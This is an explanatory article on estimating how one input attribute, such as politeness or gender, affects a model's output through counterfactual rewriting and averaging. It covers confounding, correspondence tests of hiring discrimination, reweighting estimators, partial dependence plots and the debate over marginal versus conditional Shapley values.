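# Changing one attribute of an input to explain a model's behaviour: counterfactual transformations and averaging over the rest

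## What does it mean to change one attribute of an input?

People who build or audit machine-learning models often need to know which properties of an input a model responds to. A common way to find out is to change one property, keep everything else the same, and compare the model's output before and after. The average difference over many inputs estimates how much the property matters. Researchers do this with models that classify text, read X-rays or sort emergency patients by urgency. For language models, which take in and produce text, the input is called a prompt, and *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) calls this method counterfactual prompting.

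Suppose we want to know whether a reward model gives higher scores to polite answers. Developers use reward models to train language models. Each one takes a question and an answer and returns a number that rates the answer's quality. Here we treat the model as a function, so the same text always produces the same number.

One way to estimate how tone affects a model's scores is to take a few thousand answers labelled for tone and subtract the average score of the impolite ones from the average score of the polite ones. This is quick, but the result can be badly wrong because polite answers tend to differ from impolite ones in more than tone. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the negative texts also have more typos and sloppier formatting, so a comparison of positive with negative texts also picks up the effect of the typos.

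Suppose, for example, that a model gives 8 to answers without typing errors and 5 to answers with them, regardless of tone. If 90% of the polite answers but only half of the impolite ones are free of errors, the polite answers average 7.7 and the impolite ones 6.5. Politeness then appears to add 1.2 points, although it has no effect on the score. Collecting more answers with the same mix would not remove the gap.

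The other way is to rewrite every answer in the opposite tone and score both versions. A polite answer with three typing errors becomes a rude answer with the same three typing errors, and its score stays at 5. The difference is zero for every answer, which is correct for this model.

In this example, tone is the *attribute*, a property of the input that can take different values. *The rest of the input* is everything else about the answer, such as what it recommends, its length, its layout and its typing errors. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2025) divides a text in the same way, into the "focal" attribute and the "non-focal" remainder. An answer and its rewritten version form a *counterfactual pair*, two inputs that differ in one attribute and agree in the rest. The pair is called "counterfactual" because the rewritten version is the answer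 as it would have been with a different tone.

Rewriting is an *intervention* because the experimenter sets the tone. Picking polite answers out of a dataset is only selection, and the selected answers will also tend to have whatever else usually accompanies politeness. The false 1.2 points are due to *confounding*, a misleading association between attribute and output that arises because the attribute occurs together with something else that affects the output. Confounding is hard to avoid in ordinary text. Lin and colleagues mention film scripts, where humour tends to come with optimism and positive emotion, so comparing funny scripts with unfunny ones also means comparing cheerful scripts with gloomy ones.

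With a more complex scoring model, the difference would vary from pair to pair. Politeness might raise the score of a refusal a lot but that of a recipe very little. To get a single figure, the experimenter *marginalises* over the rest of the input, which means averaging over its possible versions with stated weights. The result is the *average effect* of politeness, the mean change in score when the tone changes and the rest stays the same. This figure depends on the weights the experimenter chooses. If most of the answers in the dataset are recipes, the average mostly reflects the effect of politeness on recipes.

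One can also average over the attribute and keep the rest of the input fixed. This is easy to confuse with averaging over the rest, because both are called marginalising. In *Counterfactual Marginalisation*, Ibrahim, Warr and colleagues (2026) start from a single patient's chest X-ray and use an image generator to produce sixteen versions of it, one for each combination of two sexes and eight ages between 20 and 90, with the patient's other features unchanged. They then average the probability of disease that a classifier assigns to the sixteen images. They weight the images equally, but also allow weights that match the make-up of the test set or an outside population. The result is a prediction for that patient with the influence of age and sex averaged away. Averaging over the rest of the input, as in the politeness example, instead measures how strongly an attribute influences the prediction.

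*Invariance* to an attribute is a stricter condition than an average effect of zero. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) defines a model as invariant to an attribute when changing only that attribute never changes the output. If politeness raises a scoring model's score by one point for half of all answers and lowers it by one point for the other half, its average effect is zero, but the model is not invariant to politeness.

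### The same design in experiments on employers

The effect of changing one attribute is easier to measure in models than in people. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021), a survey of work on cause and effect in text, gives the example of an online forum whose managers wonder whether a female icon beside a post reduces the number of likes it gets. Each post appeared with only one icon, so nobody can observe how many likes it would have had with the other. This is the basic obstacle to causal claims about people. It mostly disappears when studying a model, because the experimenter can run the model on both versions of an input.

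Social scientists developed the design to work around the obstacle in their studies of discrimination. In the written version, called a *correspondence test*, an investigator answers advertisements with applications from invented people who are equally qualified but differ in, say, race or sex, which the name conveys. According to *Correspondence Tests*, an encyclopedia entry on the method, Roger Jowell and Patricia Prescott-Clarke introduced it with a test of racial discrimination in England in 1969. Two identical letters would have revealed the test, so the letters had to differ a little. Investigators regularly swapped them between the candidates so that neither always had the better-written one.

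In the best-known study of this type, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) studied whether American employers treat Black and White applicants differently. They explain why labour surveys cannot settle the question. Researchers can use surveys to compare workers with similar recorded skills, but employers observe a great deal that surveys leave out, and any gap in outcomes could come from those unrecorded differences. Comparing polite and impolite answers in a dataset has the same flaw.

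So they created fictitious applicants from real résumés posted on two job-search websites. They altered the résumés enough to protect their owners and sorted them into a higher-quality and a lower-quality group before adding names. To find names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 for first names much more frequent among babies of one race than of the other. Then they asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each name, 30 people per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively African-American in the birth records, because many respondents did not associate them with African-Americans.

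Between July 2001 and May 2002, the two economists answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements in Boston and Chicago for jobs in sales, administration, clerical work and customer service. They usually sent each employer four different résumés, two from the higher-quality group and two from the lower. In each pair, they randomly assigned an African-American-sounding name to one résumé and a White-sounding name to the other. They sent a total of 4,870 résumés, half under each kind of name.

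| Résumés | Callbacks, White-sounding names | Callbacks, African-American-sounding names | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.20 |
| Lower quality | 8.50% | 6.19% | 2.31 |
| Higher quality | 10.79% | 6.70% | 4.09 |

In Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, a White-sounding name on a résumé raised the chance of a callback by half, about as much as eight more years of work experience would have. They assigned the names at random, so they can attribute the gap to the names.

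No employer saw the same résumé under two names, so the study contains no counterfactual pairs in the strict sense. Instead, randomisation made the two groups of résumés alike on average in education, experience and everything else, which is enough to estimate an average effect. A scoring model keeps no memory of the previous text, so an experimenter can submit both versions in an exact pair and compare their scores directly.

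The average depends on which inputs go into it, as the lower rows of the table show. The gap was nearly twice as wide among the better résumés, so a study that sent only those would have reported a larger effect from the same employers. Employers also differed in which names they favoured. About 83 percent of the advertisements produced no callback for anyone, while employers favoured the White-sounding names in 8.4 percent of cases and the African-American-sounding names in 3.5 percent. Some of those cases are surely due to chance, and we can infer little about any one employer from the average of 3.2 points.

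They acknowledge that they changed names rather than race itself. Some employers may not have noticed the name, or may have read social class into it as well as race. To check on class, they looked up the education of mothers who had given their children each name, and found little relation between that and the name's callback rate. This makes it more plausible that employers were responding to race, but going from names to race is still a separate step in the argument. Someone who adds "please" to a text and reports the effect of politeness is taking the same kind of step.

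### Attributes of form and attributes of content

The attribute being changed can be, for example, the tone of an answer or the gender of a patient in a medical note. These two differ in what else in the input can stay fixed when they change, though write-ups of such tests often treat them alike.

Tone, language and layout are attributes of form. They concern how a text puts something, so in principle the whole meaning can stay while the attribute changes. A branch of language technology called style transfer attempts exactly this, and *Text Style Transfer* (2024), an overview of the field, names politeness and formality among the attributes that its systems are meant to control while preserving content. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, give a formal sentence, "Please, let us know of your needs", and a casual counterpart,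 "What do you want?" The request is the same in both. (Whether *only* the formality has changed is another matter. The second is also shorter, and rather brusque.)

A patient's gender is part of what the note reports, so changing it changes the meaning, and only the *other* content can stay the same. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that assign priority to emergency patients, switches the patient's gender and first name and holds constant the complaint, vital signs, medical history, medications and allergies. It also includes versions in which only the gender or only the name changes. It excludes 22 case descriptions that involve pregnancy or testicular, ovarian, prostate or cervical complaints, because the swap would produce an implausible patient. Attributes of form, such as politeness, seldom have this problem, because almost any content can be phrased politely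 or rudely.

Some attributes are hard to classify as either style or content. Troiano and colleagues doubt that sentiment is a matter of style, because "this restaurant has awesome pizza" and "this restaurant has awful pizza" are written in the same manner but make opposite claims. The variety of English is also hard to classify. In an example from the survey by Feder and colleagues, a text is changed from American to British usage, so "colors" becomes "colours". Whether "congress" should become "parliament" depends on the attribute. It should not if the attribute is spelling, but perhaps it should if the attribute is the country the text comes from, and then part of the content changes too. The experimenter has to decide which attribute is under study before deciding what counts as the rest of the input.

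The distinction also affects what one may conclude from a change in output. If two versions of a medical note differ only in the hospital's writing style, the patient has the same illness in both, so at least one of two different diagnoses is wrong. Changing an attribute of content, however, may change the correct output. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) gives an example from the detection of abusive comments. "That's so gay" is often an insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a model that gave both the same rating would miss this difference. In medicine, too, Yang and colleagues point out that it is sometimes right for a model to take demographic facts into account. They say that their tests measure sensitivity to these facts but don't establish whether that sensitivity is appropriate. Similarly, the scoring model's extra marks for courtesy are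 a defect if the score is meant to track factual accuracy, but quite possibly what the developer wanted if it is meant to track how well an answer would serve a customer.

### The kind of explanation that results

This type of test produces statements such as "making an answer polite raises its score by half a point on average, over answers of this sort", which explain the model's behaviour in terms of properties that a person can recognise and name. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2020) call such properties concepts and contrast them with single words, which are all that many explanation tools can handle. They also distinguish local explanations, about one input, from global ones, about the model's behaviour in general. A single counterfactual pair gives a local explanation, and the average over many pairs gives a global one.

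Feder and colleagues' running example shows what the causal form of the statement adds. A classifier judges the sentiment of news articles, and its verdicts correlate with mentions of a controversial politician. The classifier may be politically biased, or it may be responding only to the heated adjectives that fill articles about that politician. Correlations cannot separate these explanations when the name and the adjectives nearly always appear together. Comparing articles that differ only in the politician, or only in the adjectives, could separate them, but they stress how hard such articles are to write.

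The statement does not describe how the model computes a score from the text. *CausaLM* explicitly distinguishes how concepts in a text affect a model's decision from how information flows through the model's components. Politeness could raise two models' scores by the same average of half a point, even if one model detects "please" and "thank you" and the other broadly estimates how pleasant a text is to read. To tell the models apart, an experimenter would need other pairs, such as a curt answer with and without "please" added, or would have to intervene inside the network.

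## Why does averaging over everything else isolate one attribute's effect?

A few lines of algebra show where the false 1.2-point effect of politeness in the earlier example comes from and why rewriting the answers removes it.

We can write each input as a pair (A, B), where A is the attribute and B is the rest. For politeness, A is 1 if an answer is polite and 0 if it is not. The model's score is a function f(A, B), so every answer has a score for its polite version, f(1, B), and one for its impolite version, f(0, B), although the dataset contains only one of them. The effect of politeness on that answer's score is f(1, B) − f(0, B).

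The plain comparison subtracts the average score of the impolite answers from that of the polite ones. If E stands for an average and the vertical bar for "among answers with", then

```
plain difference = E[f(1,B) | A=1] − E[f(0,B) | A=0]
```

The two averages cover different answers, so B changes along with A. To separate the two changes, we add and subtract the average score that the polite answers would get if someone rewrote them impolitely, E[f(0,B) | A=1]. This gives

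```
plain difference =   E[f(1,B) − f(0,B) | A=1]
                   + E[f(0,B) | A=1] − E[f(0,B) | A=0]
```

The top line is the average effect of politeness on the answers that are polite. The bottom line uses only the scores of impolite versions, so it compares the polite answers with the impolite ones on everything except tone. Statisticians call this difference *selection bias*. *Selection Problem*, part of an online data-analysis textbook, gives the same formula for any treatment.

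If B has the same distribution in both groups, the two averages in the bottom line are equal and cancel. This holds for any function f, so the experimenter does not need to know which features of B influence the score. Random assignment, as in Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment, makes the distributions equal on average. Rewriting makes them exactly equal, because each B appears once with the polite tone and once with the impolite one.

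### An example with typing errors

Suppose a model scores answers by this rule, in which "polite" and "typos" are each either 1 or 0:

```
score = 2·polite − 3·typos − polite·typos
```

Politeness adds 2 points and typos take off 3. An answer with both loses one more point, so politeness adds only 1 point to an answer with typos. Of 1,000 answers, half are polite. Typos occur in 10% of the polite answers and 50% of the impolite ones.

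| | Polite answers | Impolite answers | Score if polite | Score if impolite | Effect of politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typos | 450 | 250 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Typos | 50 | 250 | −2 | −3 | 1 |

The polite answers average 1.6 and the impolite ones −1.5, so the plain difference is 3.1. But politeness never adds more than 2 points to any answer.

Rewriting the 500 polite answers impolitely would cost 2 points in 90% of cases and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.9. The rewritten answers would average −0.3, compared with −1.5 for the answers that were impolite to begin with. The gap of 1.2 is the selection bias, and 1.9 + 1.2 = 3.1. (It matches the 1.2 points of the earlier example because typos again cost 3 points and are again 40 percentage points more common among the impolite answers.)

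Rewriting the 500 impolite answers politely would raise their scores by 1.5 points on average, and over all 1,000 answers the average effect is 1.7. These figures differ from 1.9 only because of the last term in the rule. With that term, the average effect is 2 minus the share of answers with typos, which is 10% among the polite answers, 50% among the impolite ones and 30% overall. Without it, politeness would add 2 points to every answer and all three averages would be 2, but the plain difference would still be too high by 1.2.

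### Which answers should the average cover?

The 1.9 is how much a polite tone adds, on average, to the scores of the polite answers. The 1.5 is how much the impolite answers would gain, on average, from a polite rewrite, which matters to a developer who worries that a language model could raise its scores just by adding courtesies. The 1.7 is the average effect of tone on the score across the whole dataset. Statisticians call these averages the effect on the *treated*, the effect on the *untreated* and the overall average effect, where "treated" means having the attribute.

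The choice between them can change the sign of the answer. Causal Inference: The Mixtape's *Potential Outcomes Causal Model*, a textbook chapter, has an example with ten cancer patients whose life spans after surgery and after chemotherapy are both known. A perfect doctor gives each patient the better treatment. The five who get surgery live 4.4 years longer on average than they would have with chemotherapy, while surgery would have cost the other five 3.2 years. Over all ten patients, the average effect of surgery is a gain of 0.6 years. But a plain comparison of the two groups' actual life spans gives −0.4, so surgery looks slightly harmful. The chapter splits this figure into three parts:

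```
plain difference =   overall average effect
                   + selection bias
                   + share untreated × (effect on treated − effect on untreated)
```

The plain difference is −0.4 = 0.6 − 4.8 + 3.8 for the patients and 3.1 = 1.7 + 1.2 + 0.2 for politeness. The last term is needed because the plain difference contains the effect on the treated, which for politeness is 0.2 above the overall average effect.

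You can also average over inputs outside the dataset, such as the answers the model will score in practice. If only 5% of those answers contain typos, the relevant average effect is 1.95.

### Estimating the effect from texts that nobody has rewritten

Readers, unlike a model, can't come to a second version of a text with fresh eyes. Lin and colleagues deal with this harder case. They want to know how an attribute of a text changes readers' responses, and all they have is existing texts and the responses to them. They define the *isolated causal effect* as

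```
isolated effect = average of Y(1,B) − Y(0,B), with B drawn from P*
```

Y is the reader's response, and P* is the *target distribution*, a mix of versions of the rest of the text that the researcher chooses and uses for both values of the attribute. The mix can come from the whole dataset, the texts that have the attribute, or some other collection of texts.

The *natural causal effect*, by contrast, leaves B with the distribution it naturally has at each value of the attribute. In the typos example, the natural effect is 3.1, and the isolated effect is 1.7 or 1.9 depending on the target. The natural effect is the right quantity for forecasting how much better polite answers will score, as people actually write them, but it is a poor guide to what to change. Lin and colleagues give the example of machine-generated texts in which factual errors come with inflammatory language. The natural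 effect of the errors on readers includes part of the effect of the inflammatory language, so a developer can't use it to decide which of the two to fix.

Estimating the isolated effect from existing texts takes three assumptions:

- *Consistency*: the response on record is the response to the A and B that the researcher uses to describe the text.
- *No unmeasured confounding*: among texts with the same B, those with the attribute and those without it do not differ in anything else that affects the response.
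- *Overlap*: every version of the rest can occur both with the attribute and without it.

Lin and colleagues argue that many language datasets satisfy the second assumption because their makers assign texts to readers at random. They consider consistency the hardest assumption to satisfy, since it can fail whenever the description of B omits something important. Both assumptions are easier to satisfy when testing a model, because nothing outside the input affects the output, and an experimenter who rewrites a text has to keep B unchanged but does not have to describe it.

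Given these assumptions, researchers can make the two groups alike by *reweighting* them, which means counting some texts more than others. Each text's weight is 1 divided by the probability that a text with the same B has the same value of the attribute. In the example, 300 answers have typos but only 50 of them are polite, so each polite answer with typos counts six times. Each polite answer without typos counts 700/450 times, or about 1.56. With these weights, typos make up 30% of the polite group, as in the whole dataset, and the group's average score falls from 1.6 to 0.8. Reweighting the impolite group in the same way raises its average from −1.5 to −0.9. The difference is 1.7, the correct overall effect. To find the effect on the polite answers instead, researchers reweight only the impolite ones, so that 10% of them have typos, as in the polite group. The impolite average becomes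 −0.3 and the difference 1.9.

In practice, the probabilities come from a classifier that predicts the attribute from B, and the classifier may be wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore add an *outcome model*, which predicts the response from A and B. They average its predicted effect over the target distribution, then correct the result using the weighted average of its errors on the real texts. Suppose the outcome model ignores typos and predicts 1.6 for every polite answer and −1.5 for every impolite one, so its predicted effect is 3.1. With the right weights, its errors average −0.8 on the polite answers and +0.6 on the impolite ones, so the correction is −1.4 and the estimate is again 1.7. If the outcome model is right, its errors average zero whatever the weights, and the estimate needs no correction. The estimator is called *doubly robust* because it is unbiased as long as either the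 weights or the outcome model is correct.

### How much of the rest to describe

Both parts depend on a description of B, and no practical description captures everything in a text. Lin and colleagues adapt a bound on the bias that the omissions can cause:

```
|bias| ≤ σ · ν · C_Y · C_D
```

The first factor comes from σ², the outcome model's average squared error, which serves as a measure of *fidelity*. The second comes from ν², the average squared weight, which measures overlap. Smaller is better for both. In the typos example, ν² is 5.2, but it would be 4 if typos were equally common in both groups. Of the remaining factors, C_Y is how much the missing features would add to the prediction of the response, and C_D is how much they would add to the weights. Researchers have to supply C_Y and C_D themselves because both depend on features that the description leaves out. The *robustness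 value* is how large C_Y·C_D would have to be before the bias could reverse the effect's sign. It equals the size of the estimated effect divided by σν.

A fuller description improves fidelity but tends to worsen overlap. If the description is so detailed that a classifier can tell from it whether a text is polite, few or no impolite texts match the polite ones. Then either a few texts get very large weights or there is nothing to compare.

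*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) bounds the share of texts whose descriptions leave the attribute uncertain. If R is the lowest error rate with which any classifier could predict the attribute from the description, then at most a share R/α of the texts can have a probability of carrying the attribute between α and 1 − α. For example, if a classifier is wrong about only 1% of texts, no more than 10% of them have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9.

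Their remedy is to mask the words that define the attribute, such as "loved" and "hated" for sentiment, before computing the description. They tested this on 1,000 simulated datasets with a true effect of 0.5, describing each text by its mix of topics. With the full description, 99.98% of texts had probabilities outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9, and reweighting had a bias of 0.09, only slightly below the plain difference's 0.11. Masking cut the share of such texts to 1.7% and the bias to less than 0.01. They also tried erasing everything that linearly predicted the attribute from the description. That restored overlap, but the bias returned to 0.11 because the confounders also predict the attribute and were erased too.

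In a more realistic test with Amazon reviews and a small language model, masking still helped, but less. With strong confounding and a yes-or-no outcome, it reduced the bias from 0.23 to 0.10. The method works best when a list of words defines the attribute. That is a reasonable assumption for sentiment but doubtful for politeness, which can depend on a whole sentence.

Generating the texts with a language model does not remove the problem. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) steered a model to vary a chosen feature of its texts, and a naive estimate of that feature's effect was still substantially biased.

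Lin and colleagues tested their framework in two settings. For Amazon reviews, they simulated the number of "helpful" votes from ten categories of words, so they knew each category's true effect. They estimated the effect of one category at a time, using two to nine of the other categories to describe the rest of each review. The estimates generally approached the truth as they used more categories, though going from two to about five brought no improvement. As expected, fidelity improved and overlap got worse. In a version with a more complicated formula for the votes, the estimated effect of internet slang had its best robustness values with up to six categories and began to drift away from the truth with more.

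The other, harder setting used Reddit posts about two weight-loss drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, with a clinical trial as the benchmark. Most ways of representing the posts gave estimates with the right sign, and the closest estimate came from scoring each post on a modest number of interpretable categories. Two of the embeddings (long lists of numbers that language models use to represent text) gave estimates outside the trial's margin of error. Compressing them to 200 numbers brought the estimates inside it. But every confidence interval included both the trial's result and zero, so the experiment is only weak evidence that the method recovers true effects from real posts.

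If overlap is poor, the researcher can also change the target. Estimating the effect on texts that have the attribute requires matches only for those texts. Another option is to estimate the effect in the *overlap population*, which *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (2014) introduced. *Arbitrated Indirect Treatment Comparisons* (2025) lists it as a fourth possible target, alongside the treated, the untreated and everyone. It weights each kind of case by e(1 − e), where e is the share of such cases that have the attribute, so cases that almost always or almost never have it get little weight. In the typos example, e is 0.64 for answers without typos and 0.17 for answers with them. In the overlap population, 21% of answers then have typos, and the average effect is 1.79. This average describes answers that people write in both tones, which may not be the ones the researcher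 cares about.

### Averaging over the attribute instead

The other kind of averaging, over the attribute with the rest fixed, gives a new score for each answer. In the example, an answer without typos scores 2 if polite and 0 if impolite, so its averaged score is 1. An answer with typos scores −2 or −3, so its averaged score is −2.5. Changing the tone no longer affects these scores.

Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, propose this as a way to make classifiers fairer. They run the classifier on each person's data twice, once with each value of a protected attribute such as sex, and average the two outputs. The result no longer depends directly on the attribute, but it can still differ between the groups. In the politeness example, the averaged scores are 0.65 for the polite group and −0.75 for the impolite one, and typos account for the entire gap of 1.4. Arévalo and Oliva prove that, under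 further assumptions, the groups' results are equal, but on three standard datasets the gap in favourable decisions shrank by at most 38%.

Leaving the attribute out of the model is different from averaging over it with the same weights for every input. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (Zhang, Liu and Shi, 2025) explains the difference using insurance, where a European directive bars insurers from using gender to set prices. If an insurer just drops gender from its model, each customer's price becomes an average of the price for men and the price for women, weighted by how likely someone with that customer's other details is to be a man or a woman. The other details then act as a proxy for gender. Actuaries use the term *discrimination-free price* for an average that uses the same weights for every customer.

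The difference shows up in the typos example if we train a new model to predict the scores without tone as an input. It would give 1.29 to answers without typos and −2.83 to answers with them, a penalty of 4.12 for typos. The penalty in the averaged scores is 3.5, halfway between the penalties for polite and impolite answers. The extra 0.62 arises because typos are more common in impolite answers.

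*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (2021) gives another reason to use equal weights. It proves that averaging a function over a set of transformations gives the closest function, in squared error, that ignores them. For tone, the equal-weight average is therefore the closest to the original of all scores that ignore tone, provided each answer and its rewritten version are equally common. They are not equally common in the raw dataset, where the closest such score is the one with the penalty of 4.12.

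Averaged predictions can also reveal bias that doesn't show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Ibrahim and colleagues biased a chest X-ray classifier by raising its predicted probability of disease for all female patients. Doubling this shift slightly lowered the classifier's ordinary error, from 0.445 to 0.443, but raised the error of the predictions averaged over age and sex from 0.612 to 0.629.

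### What an average effect hides

Opposite effects can cancel in an average, as they nearly do in *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024). The study had a GPT model score résumés with randomly assigned names. Black candidates scored only 0.074 points lower than white candidates on average, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. Compared with white men, Black men scored 0.303 points lower, white women 0.223 higher and Black women 0.379 higher. So a Black candidate's name lowered the score by 0.303 among men and raised it by 0.156 among women. The effect of race depended on gender, which is an *interaction* like the last term in the typos example, but strong enough to reverse the sign.

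*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) compares how often thirteen models answer yes for male and female candidates. Ten favour women, by between 0.18 and 5.8 percentage points, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favours men. For Gemini-2.5-flash and GPT-5.4-mini, the gap is indistinguishable from zero. Gender may well have no effect on these two models' answers, but the averages alone can't rule out that they favour women for some jobs and men for others.

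Breaking the average down by subgroup helps if you can guess which subgroups matter. Otherwise, you can use a measure in which opposite effects can't cancel. Ibrahim and colleagues count how often changing a patient's age or sex moves the patient across the threshold for a diagnosis, in either direction. This happened in 14% of cases for a classifier that they had not deliberately biased and that they tested on X-rays from a different dataset.

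### Why pairs give more precise estimates

Randomly assigning a tone to each answer would also remove the selection bias, so it may not be obvious why an experimenter should score both versions of every answer. The reason is precision. Scores vary from answer to answer for reasons that have nothing to do with tone, and most of this variation disappears when we subtract one version's score from the other's. For n pairs,

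```
variance of the average difference = (Var[f(1,B)] + Var[f(0,B)] − 2·Cov[f(1,B), f(0,B)]) / n
```

With two separate groups of n answers, the covariance term is missing. In the typos example, the two variances are 3.36 and 1.89 and the covariance is 2.52, so the numerator is 0.21 with pairs and 5.25 with separate groups. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is therefore about 0.05 for 100 pairs and 0.23 for two random groups of 100. The random groups would need 2,500 answers each to match the precision of the 100 pairs.

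*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommend the same approach for comparing two language models on one set of questions. In that comparison, the approach helps to the extent that both models do badly on the same questions.

The gain from pairing is often smaller than in this example. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) reports how much pairing helps when comparing image classifiers' accuracy before and after the images are altered. For digital corruptions, pairing cut the variance to about a third, and so cut the standard error by about 40%. For images recaptured under extreme conditions, it cut the standard error by less than 10%, because accuracy on the altered images hardly varied and the original results had little variation to explain.

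Ibrahim and colleagues make a related argument about small subgroups. To estimate a classifier's average prediction for women, we can use the X-rays of the women in the test set, or generate a female version of every patient's X-ray and average over them all. The generated versions give a larger sample, and the advantage grows as the subgroup gets rarer. The generator adds noise, but if women made up 10% of the test set, the estimate from generated X-rays would still be at least as precise as long as the variance of this noise was no more than 90% of the ordinary variance of the predictions.

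This argument depends on the two averages being estimates of the same number, which is true only if the rest of the input has the same distribution in every subgroup. Ibrahim and colleagues partly met this condition by giving the sexes equal disease rates in their balanced test sets. The condition fails in the typos example, where the polite answers in the dataset average 1.6 but the polite versions of all 1,000 answers average 0.8.

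## How does this compare with averaging over or removing input features?

Statisticians worked out how to average over the rest of the input well before today's language models, mostly for models that work on tables. Such a model takes a list of *features*, which are separate values such as a house's age and number of rooms. The attribute under study is often a single feature, so the analyst can change it by overwriting one column instead of rewriting a text.

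The best-known tool of this kind is the *partial dependence plot*, which the statistician Jerome Friedman proposed in 2001. To draw one, the analyst picks a value for the feature, writes it into every row of a dataset, runs the model on all the rows and averages the outputs. Repeating this for other values gives a curve. If a is the chosen value and B_i stands for the other features in row i, the height of the curve is

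```
PD(a) = E[f(a,B)] ≈ (1/n) · Σ f(a, B_i)
```

In the typos example, the partial dependence on tone is 0.8 for "polite" and −0.9 for "impolite". The difference, 1.7, is the overall average effect of politeness. So for an attribute with two values, partial dependence and the average over counterfactual pairs are the same calculation.

Leaving out the averaging step gives one curve per row, f(a, B_i), called an *individual conditional expectation* curve. A counterfactual pair is one of these curves with only two points. Curves that are not parallel reveal an interaction, which the average hides. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) plots these curves for a model that predicts the fuel economy of 398 cars. As the acceleration time increases from 15 to 20 seconds, the prediction falls for some cars and rises for others, and the average effect is small.

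### When does the plot show a causal effect?

That depends on whether we mean an effect on the model's output or on the real outcome that the model predicts.

Zhao and Hastie, who are interested in the real outcome, point out that Friedman's formula is identical to the *back-door adjustment*, which Judea Pearl published in 1993 as a way to estimate causal effects from observational data. So a partial dependence plot can show how a feature affects the real outcome, but only if the model predicts well, none of the other features is an effect of the plotted feature, and together they account for every common cause of that feature and the outcome.

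Zhao and Hastie's main example uses house prices and air pollution in 506 areas around Boston. They assume that pollution does not influence the other features, such as the crime rate and the number of rooms, and that no common cause is missing from the data. Under these assumptions, prices hardly respond to nitrogen oxides until the concentration reaches about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then they drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is causal or comes from an unrecorded confounder.

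Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2024), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, ask about the model's output instead, which requires no such conditions. They prove that partial dependence always shows *natural direct effects*. These are the effects of changing a feature while keeping everything that this change would alter in turn at its original value. (The next section covers these downstream properties, or mediators.) The result holds because the changed row keeps its original values everywhere except in that one column. The analyst feeds the model this same row when drawing an individual curve, so the outputs agree at every point and so do their averages.

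Loftus and colleagues stress that the theorem does not necessarily apply to the real outcome. They simulate data in which parental income raises school funding and funding raises graduates' salaries, but income lowers salaries if funding stays the same. A random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) trained on these data predicts higher salaries when income rises and funding stays the same. The plot therefore describes the random forest correctly but gets the direction of income's effect on graduates' salaries wrong. Similarly, a test showing that a scoring model gives extra points for politeness is evidence about the model, not about whether polite answers are better.

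### Marginal and conditional averaging

Partial dependence averages over the same rows for every value of the feature, so it uses the *marginal* distribution of the other features. The alternative is to average only over the rows that already have the value in question, which uses the *conditional* distribution.

A small example shows how much the two can differ. A model takes two features, x1 and x2, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. It returns x1 and ignores x2. In the data, x2 equals x1 90% of the time.

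For the marginal average, we set x2 to 1 in every row. Half of the rows still have x1 = 1, so the average output is 0.5. Setting x2 to 0 in every row also gives 0.5, so the effect of x2 is 0. For the conditional average, we use only the rows where x2 is 1. In 90% of them x1 is also 1, so the average output is 0.9. Where x2 is 0, the average is 0.1. The conditional average therefore gives x2 an effect of 0.8, even though the model never uses x2.

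Conditional averaging is the plain comparison from the typos example, and it has the same selection bias. Some researchers still defend it as a way of explaining models, and most of the debate has been about Shapley values.

### The dispute over Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among the players. Applied to a model, it divides the gap between the output for one input and the average output among that input's features. We reveal the features one at a time, credit each with the change in expected output when its turn comes, and average these credits over all possible orders. With two features, the credit for x2 is

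```
φ2 = ½·[v(x2) − v(none)] + ½·[v(x1,x2) − v(x1)]
```

where v is the expected output when we know only the features in brackets. To compute v, we have to average over the features that we don't know, and we can do this in either way. For an input with x1 = x2 = 1, the small case gives

| Known features | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0.5 | 0.9 |
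| Both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal averaging attributes the whole gap of 0.5 to x1 and none to x2. Under conditional averaging, x2 contributes 0.4 if it is added first and 0 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.2, and x1's is 0.3.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider the case where the two features always agree. Conditional averaging then gives each feature 0.25, although the model uses only one of them. The paper responds to SHAP, a popular software package whose creators had defined Shapley values with conditional averages and used marginal averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal averages are the right definition. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers fed into the program. Whatever the causal relations in the world, those numbers cause the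 output, and an analyst can set one of them and leave the others unchanged. Conditioning on x2 = 1 instead selects inputs in which x1 is probably 1 too.

They also report experiments with linear models in which the marginal values came closer to the true values. But they defined the true value as each feature's coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is exactly the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. So the experiments measure how much the two definitions differ, but give no reason to prefer either one.

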